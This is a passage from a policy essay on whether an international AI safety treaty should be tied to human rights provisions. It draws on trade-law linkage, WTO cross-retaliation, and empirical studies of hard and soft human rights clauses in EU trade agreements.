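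The drafters would also have to decide whether a member could withdraw from only the rights provisions. If so, a government that turned repressive could drop those provisions and still be bound by the limits on catastrophic risk. Otherwise, it would have to leave the whole treaty to escape the rights provisions. That would put more pressure on it to stay, but if it left anyway, the limits might lose an essential member.

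Separating the provisions gives up the leverage that linkage was meant to provide. In the first example, the limit's slack of 2 would go unused, and the rights ban would fail again because cheating brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 4. For this reason, Spagnolo criticises world trade rules that forbid trade sanctions over outside issues and discourage retaliation across different areas of trade. In his model, such restrictions can only reduce welfare. His conclusion is less persuasive when governments might misjudge one another's gains and the provision at risk is meant to prevent a disaster.

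Trade law also offers a more limited kind of link. Limão notes that Ecuador won permission to suspend its intellectual property duties towards the European Union in response to the EU's banana policy. Ecuador was too small to hurt the EU much with tariffs, so it needed to retaliate in another area. WTO arbitrators capped the retaliation, and Ecuador settled the dispute without retaliating. An AI treaty could similarly let a panel decide which benefits a state loses and for how long, but it is not obvious how a panel could partly suspend a ban on self-replicating systems.

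### Human rights clauses in trade agreements

Many trade agreements already try to enforce human rights by threatening to withhold trade benefits. Hafner-Burton distinguishes soft standards, which mention rights without making any benefit depend on them, from hard standards, which let a partner withhold benefits from a violator. The Cotonou Agreement between the EU and African, Caribbean and Pacific states had hard standards. The treaty of COMESA, an African trade bloc, has soft standards because it recognises human rights but has no active way to punish members that violate them.

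The Cotonou Agreement described human rights as an "essential element". The EU uses this wording in many agreements so that a serious violation can count as a material breach under the Vienna Convention. Cotonou also required consultations before a party took most measures in response to a violation, so a violation did not immediately end trade.

Hafner-Burton collected data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002. She measured repression mainly on a five-point scale, based on Amnesty International's reports, that covers political murder, torture, disappearances and detention without charge. She compared members and non-members of hard and soft agreements, controlling for earlier repression, democracy, income, trade and other factors. States in hard agreements were more likely to reduce repression. She found no clear effect from soft agreements or from ratifying two major human rights treaties.

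The improvement was modest. For a state at the second-worst level, membership of a hard agreement raised the chance of improving the next year from about 44% to 51%, and lowered the chance of getting worse from 9% to 7%. The estimated effects of soft and hard agreements were also similar in the main analysis, at −0.265 and −0.255 respectively, where a negative number means less repression. The soft estimate was less precise, so it was not statistically significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence that hard standards reduce repression than that soft ones have no effect.

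Hafner-Burton's cases show how the sanction can work. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the EU set aside 22 million ecus (the euro's predecessor) for reconstruction, on condition that the new government respected basic rights. When the Rwandan army violently cleared a refugee camp, the EU withheld the money until the government agreed to prosecute those responsible. The threat alone was apparently enough in Pakistan, which passed a law against child labour while the EU was considering trade penalties.

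Other motives can make such cases hard to interpret. *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?*, from the European development policy think tank ECDPM, describes how President Clinton offered Mauritania trade benefits in 1999 after it improved its rights record. Mauritania had also recognised Israel and broken relations with Iraq.

A more general objection is that governments may accept hard standards only if they expect to meet them. In *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, Spilker and Böhmelt (2012) tested this with 249 agreements and 174 countries from 1977 to 2009. They could not obtain Hafner-Burton's data, but their own produced a similar result at first. They then matched country-years with and without hard standards on trade, democracy and ratification of human rights treaties. In the matched sample, hard standards had no significant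 effect on repression.

This is a serious challenge, but it does not show that the effect is zero. The margins of error after matching are wide enough to include a moderate benefit, and Spilker and Böhmelt did not match states on their earlier level of repression. They also contrast the EU's agreement with Chile, which had a hard clause, with its agreement with Egypt, which they say had none. But the EU's association agreement with Egypt, signed in 2001, makes human rights an essential element, and Hafner-Burton counts the EU's Mediterranean agreements as hard.

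Hafner-Burton anticipated the objection, and her separate study found that repressive states were no less likely than others to join hard agreements. About 40% of these agreements' members used frequent repression in 2002. However, poor, democratising states were the most likely to join, and they may have been about to improve anyway. The cases are good evidence that a hard clause can change a particular decision, but whether such clauses generally reduce repression is still uncertain.

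### Why trade is easier to withdraw than a safety limit

If a rights ban needs outside enforcement, threatening to withdraw trade benefits is better than threatening to drop a catastrophic-risk limit. In the example where the ban leaves a government worse off by 1 a year, breaking it is worth 3 in total. The threat of losing trade benefits worth 1.5 a year would be just enough to deter this, since all future years of those benefits are also worth 3. If the government broke the ban anyway, it would lose the trade benefits but still have its original reasons to keep the catastrophic-risk limit.

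Punishing a violation can also harm the state that does it. A state that suspends a tariff preference may pay more for some imports, but it can choose products where the suspension hurts the offender more, and it can restore the preference later. Abandoning a limit on frontier AI to punish rights violations would endanger the punishing state's own population, so the offender may not believe the threat. If the threat is believable because the punishing state wants to leave the limit anyway, the offender cannot preserve the limit by respecting rights.

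Spagnolo assumes for simplicity that cooperation never resumes after a breach, but says little would change if the punishment were temporary. With frontier AI, even a temporary suspension of cooperation could be too long, because a laboratory might use six months without limits to build a system that nobody could withdraw.

Hafner-Burton argues that trade sanctions work only if the target wants the benefit being withheld, values it more than the gains from repression, and cannot get it elsewhere without conditions. France weakened the sanctions on Rwanda by continuing to send aid. China could weaken an AI fund's sanctions in the same way by offering computing power without conditions.

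The threat would also be weakest against the states that matter most for catastrophic risk. Hafner-Burton reports that Zimbabwe preferred to lose its benefits, and that the suppliers lacked the political resolve to coerce China and Russia. In her data, 88% of the states in hard agreements had a trade agreement with the EU, which usually had far more economic power than its partner. The EU's leverage over the United States or China is much smaller, and either could retaliate.
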